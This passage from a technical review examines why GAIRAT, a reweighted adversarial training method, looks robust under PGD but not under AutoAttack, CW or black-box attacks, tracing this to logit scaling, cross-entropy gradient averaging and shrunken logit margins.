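Other groups found the same reversal with different training settings. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) compares six methods on a WRN-34-10, with the network's parameters averaged over training to limit robust overfitting. Of the six, GAIRAT had the highest accuracy under PGD-20 (67.3%) and the lowest under AutoAttack (46.4%). Standard AT had 57.5% under PGD-20 and 54.0% under AutoAttack. The paper attributes GAIRAT's PGD result to gradient masking.

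*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu et al., 2021) reports a larger gap. On a ResNet-18, GAIRAT reached 56.3% under PGD and 32.6% under AutoAttack, while standard AT reached 51.2% and 48.6%. The paper's results for a wider network are harder to use because it lists exactly the same accuracy and spread for GAIRAT under CW and AutoAttack, which may be a copying error.

Gao and colleagues also tested GAIR-TRADES, which had the highest PGD-20 score in the GAIRAT paper. On the ResNet-18 at epoch 60, it scored 7.6 points higher than TRADES under PGD but 12.9 points lower under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack deficit was 14.6 points at epoch 100, so an unlucky choice of checkpoint does not explain the result.

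Sow's and Holtz's groups had found GAIRAT 4.1 and 4.6 points behind standard AT, respectively, under AutoAttack. Across the comparisons on CIFAR-10, the deficit ranges from about 4 to 16 points. It is hard to say what determines its size because the groups used different networks, learning rates and values of λ, but GAIRAT was less robust than standard AT in every comparison.

On datasets with more classes, GAIRAT's weakness was visible without any special attack, because it was less accurate than standard AT even under PGD. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 1.7 points both in Kanai's tests and in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*. On Tiny-ImageNet, *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) reported 17.2% for GAIRAT and 24.0% for standard AT under PGD-20.

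### Black-box attacks

Fakorede and colleagues also tested GAIRAT with attacks that use only the network's outputs. Square randomly alters square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. SPSA estimates a gradient by comparing the outputs for many slightly different images. They allowed Square 5,000 queries per image and ran SPSA for 100 steps, with 256 samples for each gradient estimate. The results are averages over four runs with a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

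| Method | PGD-100 | Square | SPSA | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 54.45% | 60.12% | 61.05% | 55.17% | 51.90% |
| GAIRAT | 57.09% | 51.97% | 52.15% | 44.96% | 42.29% |
| MAIL | 58.86% | 58.34% | 59.24% | 51.26% | 47.10% |
| MART | 56.45% | 58.72% | 58.93% | 54.52% | 51.21% |

PGD uses the model's gradients, so it should normally be a stronger attack than Square or SPSA, which use only the model's outputs. With standard AT, accuracy was about six points higher under these black-box attacks than under PGD, as expected. With GAIRAT, it was about five points lower, which Fakorede and colleagues took as a possible sign that GAIRAT obscures its gradients. Kanai and colleagues found a larger difference on their small network, where GAIRAT's accuracy was 62.0% under PGD and 47.4% under SPSA.

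CW uses gradients, as PGD does, but the CW column shows that it lowered GAIRAT's accuracy seven points further than either black-box attack. GAIRAT's logits therefore still have gradients that lead to adversarial examples. PGD missed many of those examples because it followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

### The 59.64% AutoAttack score

GAIRAT's own paper reports 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack for GAIR-RST, a method that differs from GAIRAT in both its data and its loss. This figure is well above any of the AutoAttack results for standard AT given so far, but it doesn't measure the robustness of GAIRAT itself.

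GAIR-RST builds on robust self-training (RST), which adds 500,000 images from a larger collection to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An ordinary classifier supplies labels for the extra images, and the network then trains on all of them with the TRADES loss. GAIR-RST changes the second term of that loss:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta\Big[\omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}), f(x)\big) + (1-\omega)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}_{CW}), f(x)\big)\Big]$$

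$\tilde{x}$ is the PGD version of the image, $\tilde{x}_{CW}$ is the CW version, β sets the strength of the whole term and ω is GAIRAT's weight. With λ = 0, the PGD version of an image with κ = 4 gets 88% of the weight and the CW version gets 12%. At κ = 10, the CW version gets almost all of it. The two weights add up to 1 for every image, so a guarded image counts as much as an attackable one, unlike in GAIRAT.

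The score therefore does not show that GAIRAT's weighting of images withstands AutoAttack, and it shows little benefit from GAIR-RST's weighting. Unweighted RST, with the same network design and the same extra images, scored 59.53%, a difference of 0.11 points, or 11 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Two other methods with the same extra data scored 60.04% and 62.60%.

### Whether training on a single attack explains the gap

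Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues reply that nobody should expect training against one attack to protect a network against all attacks, and they suggest building more attacks into GAIRAT. They are right that adversarial training gives no guarantee about adversarial examples that its own attack misses, but this does not explain why GAIRAT did worse than standard AT, which was trained against the same single attack. On Kanai's small network, switching the test from PGD to AutoAttack lowered measured robustness by 4.5 points for standard AT and 24.3 points for GAIRAT.

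The attacks are also more alike than the reply implies. PGD, CW and AutoAttack all search the same set of permitted images, and adversarial training is meant to protect against the worst image in that set, whichever attack finds it. The logit-scaling attack is even closer to the one used in training, since it is PGD on the cross-entropy with one constant changed. That change was enough to remove GAIRAT's lead.

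Gao and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the GAIRAT paper, make the reply more specific by arguing that an image can be safe from one attack and vulnerable to another, so weights based on PGD may be too low for images that are vulnerable to CW. In a GAIRAT network, the 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW. About four-fifths of training images had weights below 0.2, so an image wrongly judged safe based on PGD would have had little influence on training.

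This version can explain why GAIRAT does worse than standard AT. But when Gao and colleagues trained GAIRAT with CW, its accuracy under CW dropped as much as before, which suggests that the wrong training attack is not the whole problem. They concluded that GAIRAT's step-count weights work only for PGD.

In another experiment, they kept PGD as the only training attack but made each image's weight proportional to $\sqrt{1-p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the true class's probability under attack. An image with $p_y = 0.2$ gets only four times the weight of one with $p_y = 0.95$. The resulting network reached 47.7% under AutoAttack, less than a point below standard AT and 15 points above GAIRAT. GAIRAT's deficit largely disappeared with these more even weights, so training against PGD alone cannot account for most of it.

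## How small logits mislead a cross-entropy attack

Multiplying a network's logits by 10 cannot change its predictions, but it removed GAIRAT's lead over standard AT under PGD. The scale of the logits affects the gradient that PGD follows. Very large logits can make that gradient exactly zero, while small logits leave it nonzero but may point it toward classes that the attack is unlikely to reach. The evidence on GAIRAT is indirect, but it fits the small-logit explanation better.

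### The gradient with scaled logits

Suppose an attack multiplies every logit by a positive constant α (not the PGD step size, which has the same symbol). The probabilities become $p_i = e^{\alpha z_i}/\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}$, and the cross-entropy gradient gains a factor of α:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \alpha \Big[(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i\Big]$$

Since the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$, this equals

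$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \alpha \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Each term points in the direction that most quickly closes the gap between one wrong class and the true class. Factoring out $1 - p_y$ gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \alpha (1-p_y) \sum_{i \ne y} s_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y), \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{\alpha z_i}}{\sum_{k \ne y} e^{\alpha z_k}}$$

Here $s_i$ is class $i$'s share of the wrong-class weight. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the positive factor $\alpha(1-p_y)$ matters only if it is so small that entries round to zero. Otherwise, $\alpha$ affects the step only through the shares.

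The ratio between the shares of wrong classes $i$ and $k$ is $e^{\alpha(z_i - z_k)}$. When α is large, the wrong class with the largest logit gets almost all the weight, and the attack moves in nearly the same direction as one that uses the CW loss. When α is close to zero, every wrong class gets nearly the same share.

### Large logits: the gradient becomes zero

Suppose the true class's logit is at least 120 above all the others. At α = 1, each $p_i$ is then at most $e^{-120}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-53}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores every $p_i$ as zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and PGD leaves the image where it started. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces a margin of 120 to 12 and raises the probability of the second most likely class to about $6 \times 10^{-6}$, which is enough to give the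 gradient a sign.

In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) calculated that this underflow begins at a margin of about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit.

Rounding can distort the gradient well before that point. At a margin of 20, 32-bit arithmetic can still store the rival's probability of $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but it rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1. If the software computes the true class's coefficient as $p_y - 1$, the result is zero, so the attack tries to raise the rival's logit but not to lower the true class's.

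Croce and Hein found a clear case of underflow in a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every entry in the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. When they divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, the zeros became less common and PGD began to work. Yu and Xu found that the margins in this defence ran into the thousands, so even 64-bit arithmetic would not have helped. In their tests, PGD on the cross-entropy left the defence's accuracy at 79.1%, barely below the 81.3% on unaltered images. PGD on the CW loss, which has no exponentials to underflow, reduced it to 40.1%.

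### Small logits: the gradient averages over too many classes

Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a logit of 1.0, one wrong class 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. The wrong class at 0.8 is the obvious target because it is only 0.2 behind the true class. At α = 1, its share of the wrong-class weight is only $e^{0.8}/(e^{0.8} + 8)$, or about 22%, and the other eight classes together get 78%. At α = 10, its share rises to $e^{8}/(e^{8} + 8)$, or 99.7%.

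Small logits can reverse the direction of an attack step. Suppose that raising one pixel by one unit increases the rival class's logit by 1 and lowers those of the other eight wrong classes by 0.5 each, all measured relative to the true class's logit. The gradient entry for that pixel then has the same sign as $s - 0.5(1-s)$, where $s$ is the rival's share of the total probability assigned to the wrong classes.

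| α | Rival's share | Weighted sum | PGD's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.9% | −0.32 | Lowers the pixel |
| 1 | 21.8% | −0.17 | Lowers the pixel |
| 2 | 38.2% | +0.07 | Raises the pixel |
| 5 | 87.2% | +0.81 | Raises the pixel |
| 10 | 99.7% | +1.00 | Raises the pixel |

The sign changes when the rival's share passes one third, at α ≈ 1.73. Raising the pixel is the right choice because the rival overtakes the true class after a change of just over 0.2 units. Lowering it would make the eight distant classes overtake the true class, but only after a change of more than 2 units.

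The gradient at α = 1 is not an error. If the logits change at these constant rates and the attack may move the pixel by at most 0.3 units, the losses are as follows:

| Pixel change | Rival minus true | Others minus true | Cross-entropy, α = 1 | Cross-entropy, α = 10 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | −1.0 | 1.561 | 0.127 | Correct |
| +0.3 | +0.1 | −1.15 | 1.534 | 1.313 | Wrong |
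| −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.85 | 1.615 | 0.008 | Correct |

At α = 1, the change that fools the network lowers the cross-entropy, while the opposite change raises it and leaves the prediction correct. Even an exhaustive search for the highest loss would therefore choose the wrong direction, so more steps, smaller steps or new starting points would not help. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives the adversarial example the highest loss. The CW loss would also lead to the adversarial example, because it compares the correct class only with the highest-scoring wrong class.

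### Which problem fits GAIRAT

Hitaj and colleagues attacked GAIRAT by multiplying its logits by a constant. They argued that this strengthened the vanished gradient and restored its flow from the loss to the image. In support, they cited Croce and Hein's experiment, in which a larger α meant fewer zeros in the gradient.

But in that experiment Croce and Hein divided the logits by α, whereas Hitaj and colleagues multiplied GAIRAT's logits by it. The attack needed smaller logits in the first case and larger ones in the second. If large logits had caused GAIRAT's gradients to vanish, multiplying the logits by 10 would have made the problem worse. A larger gradient would not help PGD by itself either, because PGD discards the gradient's size. Hitaj and colleagues did not report how many entries in GAIRAT's gradient were zero, so their explanation lacks direct support.

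The idea that the cross-entropy gradient averages over too many classes accounts for more of the evidence. It explains why multiplying GAIRAT's logits by 10 made PGD more effective, and why the CW loss exposed the weakness when a 200-step attack on the ordinary cross-entropy did not.

This explanation is also compatible with the finding that α = 10 worked better against GAIRAT than α = 100, because too large a constant can also weaken the attack. In the ten-class example, α = 600 would stretch the margin from 0.2 to 120, and the gradient would underflow. At much smaller values of α, the attack would already concentrate on a single rival class, even if another class was easier to reach. Yu and Xu varied how many of the ten logits contributed to the gradient when attacking a TRADES network, and the attack grew stronger as they increased the number from three to ten. Concentration on one rival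 may explain why multiplying the logits weakened PGD against standard AT, if that network's logits were already far enough apart.

The derivation and the ten-class example show that small logits can mislead PGD, but not that this happens in GAIRAT. The evidence on GAIRAT itself comes from two kinds of measurement. Hitaj et al. and Kanai et al. both tested its accuracy under attacks with different values of α. Kanai et al. also measured its logit margin and found it close to zero for most attacked training images.

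Small margins are only indirect evidence, because the shares depend on the gaps between the wrong classes, not on the true class's lead. If the true class had a logit of 10.0, its rival 9.8 and the others 0, the margin would again be 0.2, but the rival would have more than 99.9% of the wrong-class weight at α = 1. Such a network would be easy to fool, and PGD would easily find the right direction. A direct test would record each wrong class's share at every step of a PGD attack on GAIRAT and check how often the signs of the resulting gradient differ from those of the CW gradient.

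### Other networks with low confidence

Defences other than GAIRAT also look more robust when their logits are small. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) examined the logits of 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. One had unusually large logits. Two others had logits close to zero and never gave any class a probability above 0.51, while the remaining networks reached almost 1 on some images. The three networks with unusually large or small logits looked much more robust under ordinary PGD than under stronger attacks.

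Schwinn and colleagues corrected for both extremes with a single rule, which divides an image's logits by the largest of their absolute values and then multiplies them by a fixed constant:

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\alpha\,\frac{z}{\|z\|_\infty}\right)$$

The rescaling rule shrinks large logits and enlarges small ones. For a low-confidence network by Jin and Rinard, the rule alone reduced accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29% under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Replacing the cross-entropy with a squared-error-type loss and adding random noise to the rescaled outputs reduced accuracy further, to 7.54%. The noise led the attack to try more of the wrong classes.

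However, averaging over distant classes cannot be the whole explanation for this network. The CW loss avoids this averaging, yet accuracy under it was 47.8%, far above the 18.3% under the rescaled cross-entropy. Schwinn and colleagues suggested that small logits weaken an attack because the loss barely changes from one step to the next. Such small changes in the loss do not affect the sign of the gradient, but they might affect Auto-PGD's choice of step size, which depends on whether the loss is still rising.

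The hypersphere embedding defence fits the averaging explanation better. Yu and Xu found that its margins were all below about 0.8. PGD on the cross-entropy left 61.4% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the CW loss and 53.9% for a rescaled cross-entropy. Switching to the CW loss removed about four-fifths of the difference between the ordinary and rescaled attacks. GAIRAT resembles this network more than it resembles Jin and Rinard's, since the CW loss was very effective against it too.

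Tasks with two classes provide another check, because they have only one wrong class and so nothing to average. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the logits of a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked it by changing words or letters. Under TextFooler, which replaces words, accuracy was 17.8% for the original model, 54.4% for an overconfident version and 21.0% for an underconfident one. All three versions make the same predictions on any text, so the differences came entirely from the attack's search.

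Underconfidence had little effect under TextFooler, as expected if averaging over classes causes most of the harm in larger tasks. It had a larger effect under DeepWordBug, which changes letters, raising accuracy from 20.1% to 32.2%. Rounding is a plausible cause. The underconfident model's average confidence was 50.00007%, and only about a dozen 32-bit numbers lie between that value and 50%, so many edited texts would tie in an attack that compares their probabilities. Raina and colleagues removed most of the effect by searching for the scale at which the attack worked best, which lowered accuracy to 22.0%.

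### How much floating-point error explains

Yu and Xu argued that rounding misleads attacks on image classifiers as well, even when the logits are too small to cause underflow. They designed a loss called MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", that rescales the logits at every step:

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}} = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right)$$

Here Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, and $T$ is about 1. The gradient calculation treats Δ as a constant. If the gap is 120, the loss divides the logits by 120. In the ten-class example, the gap is 0.2, so the loss multiplies the logits by 5, which raises the rival's share from 22% to 87%.

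On CIFAR-10, MIFPE lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.7 points more than the ordinary cross-entropy attack on most of the networks that Yu and Xu tested, and by much more on the defence with huge margins. To explain the gains at small margins, they calculated the rounding error in a two-class problem and found that it rose as $T$ approached zero. An attack on a ten-class TRADES network also became weaker as $T$ approached zero. They took the similarity between the two curves as evidence that rounding weakened the attack.

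Another of their experiments counts against rounding as the main problem at small margins. They repeated the attack in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and its strength varied with $T$ in much the same way each time, apart from underflow, which began at a different point for each precision. If rounding were the main problem, 64-bit arithmetic should have largely solved it. Averaging over classes gives the same wrong direction at any precision, and this error can occur with ten classes but not with two. MIFPE may therefore work mainly because it gives the nearest rival class more weight.

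A later paper by the same group tried to find the best scale mathematically. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that the rounding error has a fixed upper limit, $2^{-23}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. The relative error is then smallest when the gradient is largest. For a correctly classified image, this means choosing the scale $c$ that maximises $c(1-p_y)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

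$$c = \frac{B(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_y)}, \qquad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_y)\,e^{c(z_j - z_y)}$$

Both $B$ and $S$ depend on $c$, so the equation has to be solved numerically. The paper also derives scales for images that the attack has already pushed into another class, and for attacks that aim at a particular class. The resulting loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates the scale at every step. In the ten-class example, it would multiply the logits by about 4.05, compared with 5 for MIFPE. Both are well above 1.73, the value at which PGD's step changes direction.

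The fixed error limit is a questionable assumption for small logits, because floating-point rounding errors generally shrink with the numbers being rounded. A smaller gradient therefore need not have a larger relative error. In practice, the new scale made little difference. T-MIFPE usually lowered measured accuracy by less than 0.2 points compared with MIFPE, and it was slightly weaker on two ImageNet networks.

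An attack that rescales the logits can also overestimate robustness. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with MMA, accuracy was 47.1% under T-MIFPE and 39.8% under AutoAttack, so a better choice of scale does not correct whatever misleads gradient attacks on MMA.

### Imbalanced gradients

Even an attack that targets only the nearest rival class can go in the wrong direction. One part of the CW loss's gradient raises the rival's logit, and the other lowers the true class's logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) showed that one part can overwhelm the other and lead the attack away from the adversarial examples.

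The paper's illustration has a single input number, which starts at 0 and can move between −2 and +2. Near the start, increasing the number lowers the true class's logit quickly and the rival's logit more slowly. The cross-entropy attack therefore increases the number to +2, where the classifier is still correct. The adversarial examples are near −2, and an attack that only tried to raise the rival's logit would have found them.

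Ma and colleagues measured the imbalance in a real network using the pixels where the two parts have opposite signs. They added up the size of the combined gradient over the pixels where the rival's part is larger in magnitude, did the same where the true class's part is larger, and divided the larger total by the smaller. Several defences had much higher ratios than standard AT. Their margin decomposition attack takes 20 steps on one part alone, switching parts at each restart, and then 80 steps on the full CW loss. It reduced the accuracy of one defence, adversarial interpolation, to 45.1%, compared with 73.1% under PGD.

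Label smoothing, which softens the training labels, was one cause. Adding strong label smoothing to standard AT raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but accuracy under margin decomposition barely changed (44.7% without it, 44.5% with it). Ma and colleagues attribute this to training that makes the outputs for the wrong classes more uniform. The cross-entropy formula implies that similar logits would also spread the gradient more evenly over those classes, so the two problems could occur together.

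But they respond differently to scaling. Changing α shifts weight from one wrong class to another, but every term still contains the full difference $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$, so no value of α can change the balance between a given wrong class and the true class. The CW loss contains the same difference, and accordingly the CW attack did no better than PGD on adversarial interpolation. Both scaling and the CW loss worked well on GAIRAT, so an imbalance between the wrong class and the true class is unlikely to be its main weakness. Ma and colleagues did not test GAIRAT.

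### Whether this is gradient masking

Researchers disagree about what counts as "gradient masking". Hitaj and colleagues apply the term to GAIRAT, and Raina and colleagues apply it to both overconfident and underconfident models. Ma and colleagues call imbalanced gradients a new type of gradient masking, but distinguish them from the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. The four defences that Ma and colleagues examined most closely passed all the usual checks for obfuscation. For example, gradient-free attacks did no better than PGD, and testing 100,000 random points around each image found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

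The underconfident case meets the broad definition of gradient masking, because adversarial examples exist but the gradient that the attack follows does not lead to them. The word "masking" is misleading here, though, because it suggests that useful information is hidden or lost, as happens when the gradient underflows. When logits are small, their individual gradients can still be fully informative, but cross-entropy combines them in a way that favours the wrong direction. An attacker can correct this by changing one constant or switching to the CW loss.

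It is therefore more precise to say that such a network masks the gradient of the cross-entropy. The distinction matters because an evaluator who only checks for zero gradients, or switches to higher-precision arithmetic, would find nothing wrong.

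## How unequal weights shrink logit margins

GAIRAT's weights change both the gradient that PGD follows and which images are safe. To find the cause, Kanai and colleagues examined the logit margins of the training images. They found that GAIRAT and MAIL removed the large margins that standard AT gives to easy images, without giving hard images large margins.

### Two groups of images become one

Kanai and colleagues attacked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at the end of training and plotted a histogram of the logit margins. With standard AT on their small network, the histogram had two peaks. They took the peak at small margins to be the hard images, which lie near the decision boundary, and the peak at large margins to be the easy ones. With GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and MMA, the histogram had a single, sharper peak close to zero. If the weights had worked as intended, the hard images' margins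 would have grown to match those of the easy images.

The average margins at the end of training show how much the methods differ:

| Method | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, wide | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 3.66 | 6.96 | 2.41 | 7.55 |
| MART | 3.46 | 5.65 | 1.76 | 8.08 |
| MMA | −0.56 | 2.73 | −2.07 | 4.31 |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 3.91 |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 0.20 | −0.68 | 1.17 |

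GAIRAT and MAIL fit the description well, but MART does not. Its average margin is close to standard AT's on the small network and higher on SVHN, perhaps because it leaves its main loss terms unweighted. The distributions have long tails, so a method's margins can peak near zero and still have a fairly high average.

Adversarial training does not always produce the two groups either. On SVHN, standard AT had two peaks at epoch 100 but only one at epoch 200. TRADES had two peaks on CIFAR-10, but they were close together.

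A histogram also doesn't show how each image's margin changed. Few images had large margins after weighted training, but a hard image's margin may have grown slightly while an easy image's fell below it. Recording each image's margin before and after the weights took effect would show whether this happened.

MAIL's own difficulty score, the probability margin, would not have shown the two groups. When only two classes have appreciable probability, logit margins of 5 and 10 correspond to probability margins of 0.987 and 0.9999, so nearly all correctly classified images score close to 1.

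### The "potentially misclassified" criterion

A small logit margin is dangerous only if a permitted perturbation can close it. Kanai and colleagues therefore compared the margin with how fast the logits can change. Let $L_k$ be the Lipschitz constant of logit $k$, the most it can change per unit of perturbation. They call an image potentially misclassified if

$$z_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} z_k(x) < \left(\max_k L_k + L_y\right)\epsilon$$

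A perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ can lower the true class's logit by at most $L_y\epsilon$ and raise any other logit by at most $\max_k L_k\,\epsilon$. If the margin is at least the sum of these two bounds, no such perturbation can change the prediction.

Suppose the two constants add up to 100. At a limit of 8/255, the margin can shrink by at most 3.1, so an image with a margin of 4 is safe. Dividing every logit by 10 reduces the margin to 0.4 and the largest possible drop to 0.31, so the image is still safe. But if the margin falls to 0.4 while the constants stay the same, the margin is smaller than the possible drop of 3.1, and the image is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

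Lipschitz constants are too hard to compute for a deep network, so Kanai and colleagues replaced them with the size of each logit's gradient at the image. An image that passes the resulting test may still be unsafe, because the gradient may be steeper elsewhere within the perturbation limit. The test can also fail an image that has no adversarial example, because it assumes that both logits change as unfavourably as possible at the same time.

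Even so, methods with a high proportion of potentially misclassified test images tended to have low accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of the weighted methods had a higher proportion of these images than standard AT. Dividing all the logits by a constant cannot change this proportion, so the weights must have done more than shrink the logits uniformly.

The average margin alone is a poorer guide to robustness. MAIL has smaller average margins than GAIRAT on both CIFAR-10 networks and on SVHN, but is more accurate under AutoAttack in all three cases. The comparison is inexact because the margins come from the end of training and the AutoAttack scores from the best checkpoint. The other half of the criterion is the smoothness of the network's outputs, which makes a given margin harder for an attack to overcome. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), TRADES networks had the smoothest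 outputs of all those compared.

### Why low weights cost so much margin

Kanai and colleagues also analysed a simplified problem with a single image, whose logits training can move freely. All $K$ logits start at zero and follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = w(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{dz_k}{dt} = -w\,p_k \quad (k \ne y)$$

The wrong classes start equal and stay equal, so the margin is $m = z_y - z_k$ for any of them. Each wrong class has probability $p_k = 1/(e^m + K - 1)$, and $1 - p_y$ is $K-1$ times as large. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

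$$\frac{dm}{dt} = w(1-p_y+p_k) = \frac{Kw}{e^m + K - 1}$$

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and integrating from $m = 0$ at $t = 0$ gives

$$e^m + (K-1)\,m = Kwt + 1$$

The table solves this equation for ten classes and a training time of 1,000, in arbitrary units.

| Weight | Margin | Change from weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | +2.3 |
| 2 | 9.9 | +0.7 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | −2.4 |
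| 0.018 | 4.9 | −4.3 |
| 0.000045 | 0.045 | −9.2 |

Once the margin is large, the exponential dominates and $m$ is roughly $\log(Kwt)$. Doubling the weight then adds only about $\log 2$, or 0.7, to the margin, because the network already classifies the image confidently and so the gradient has almost vanished. When $wt$ is small, the margin is roughly $wt$, so an image with very little weight has a margin close to zero.

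Over much of this range, the formula is nearly symmetric, since a tenfold increase adds 2.3 and a tenfold decrease subtracts 2.4. The imbalance arises because the weights must average 1. A method can cut the weight of most images by a factor of thousands, but it can raise the weight of the rest only by a factor of a few.

In the earlier batch of ten images, seven of them guarded, normalisation with λ = 0 gives the image with κ = 0 a weight of about 4 and each guarded image a weight of about 0.00018. In the simplified problem, the κ = 0 image's margin would rise from 9.2 to 10.6, while each guarded image's margin would fall to 0.18.

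### What the simplified problem leaves out

Kanai and colleagues checked their analysis by training networks with cross-entropy and with another loss, which their theory predicts will produce margins twice as large in the long run. The measured ratios were between 1.56 and 1.87. These results are reasonable support for the growth formula, but the researchers gave every image the same weight, so they did not test the effect of unequal weights.

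The formula also fits GAIRAT less well than the last row of the table suggests. The weight of 0.000045 is for λ = 0, but Kanai and colleagues trained GAIRAT with λ = 3, for which the smallest raw weight is 0.018. At a training time of 1,000, that weight only halves the margin. A training time of about 7 would reproduce standard AT's average margin of 3.66, and a weight of 0.018 would then give a margin of 0.13, much closer to GAIRAT's measured 0.26. The prediction therefore depends heavily on a time scale that nobody has measured.

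A more basic limitation of the simplified problem is that margins never shrink, and a low weight only slows their growth. Kanai and colleagues weighted all images equally for the first 50 epochs, so in the simplified problem easy images would have kept any large margins they had gained by then. Margins can shrink in a real network because the same parameters process every image, so training on one image changes the logits of the others.

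Xu and colleagues derived a formula that makes this dependence explicit. Let $\hat{x}_i$ be the point on the decision boundary closest to image $i$, and $\phi_i$ the logit margin for that image's class. If training takes weighted gradient steps, the distance from image $i$ to the boundary changes at the rate

$$s_i = -\frac{1}{\|\nabla_x \phi_i(\hat{x}_i)\|_1}\sum_j w_j\,\nabla_\theta \phi_i(\hat{x}_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell_j$$

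where $\ell_j$ is the loss on attacked image $j$. The image's own weight appears in only one term of the sum. Every other image pushes the boundary away from it or towards it, depending on whether their gradients agree. Taking away an easy image's weight removes the term most likely to protect it and leaves it to the effects of the others. Those effects can be harmful even with equal weights, as the boundary measurements by Xu and colleagues showed for standard AT.

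The simplified problem also keeps each weight fixed, while GAIRAT recalculates κ at every update. An easy image that drifts towards the boundary becomes easier to attack, so its κ falls and its weight rises. Training then pushes it away from the boundary until its weight drops again. Images would tend to collect where PGD only just succeeds. This is a conjecture, but it would explain a single sharp peak near zero better than fixed weights do.

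### Overlapping classes and high entropy

In *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*, Kim, Tack and colleagues traced the problem to the network's features, the internal representation from which it computes the logits. They observed that earlier weighting methods made the features of attacked images from different classes overlap. More predictions then had high entropy, meaning the network spread its probability over several classes, and these predictions were easy to flip. They argued that this made the networks more vulnerable to targeted attacks, which push an image towards a chosen wrong class.

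Entropy and logit margin often change together, but they measure different things. In the ten-class example with logits of 1.0, 0.8 and eight zeros, the margin is 0.2 and the entropy is 2.21, close to the maximum of 2.30. Raising the first two logits to 10.0 and 9.8 leaves the margin at 0.2 but lowers the entropy to 0.69, because only two classes remain plausible. Multiplying the original logits by 10 lowers the entropy to 0.37 without changing any prediction. High entropy therefore cannot by itself make a network less robust. Entropy also does not account for how fast the logits change, unlike the criterion of Kanai and colleagues.

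Other work suggests that high entropy need not be harmful. In *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) analyzed TRADES and argued that high-entropy models can be better at learning robustness. Kanai and colleagues considered the logit margin a better guide to robustness than entropy.

Overlap between classes is not always a fault. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and lorries. They multiplied each feature by its weight in the final layer, averaged these values over the attacked test images in each class, and measured how similar the averages were between classes. During standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the similarity rose until robustness peaked around epoch 108 of 200, then fell as robust overfitting set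 in.

Wei and colleagues argue that a wheel helps to rule out birds and frogs but also raises the logit for "lorry" on a picture of a car. Once the training loss is low, cross-entropy can fall further only if the network relies less on such features. However, Wei and colleagues compared class averages, while Kim and colleagues studied individual attacked images whose classes become hard to tell apart. The findings are compatible because two classes can share many features and still be easy to separate, but evidence of shared features alone would not show that weighting did damage.

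### Lost influence of easy images

Fakorede and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, which they called likely but not proven: earlier weighting methods greatly reduce the influence of less vulnerable images. This agrees with Kanai and colleagues' conclusion that networks trained with weighting are weaker than those trained with standard AT specifically around easy images.

Smaller margins on easy images need not reduce robustness. Li and Spratling (2025) found that adversarial training gives many of the least vulnerable training images excessively large margins along the direction of attack, so a method could safely reduce those margins somewhat. Robustness suffers when an image's margin falls below what the perturbation limit requires, and near-zero weights do nothing to prevent that.

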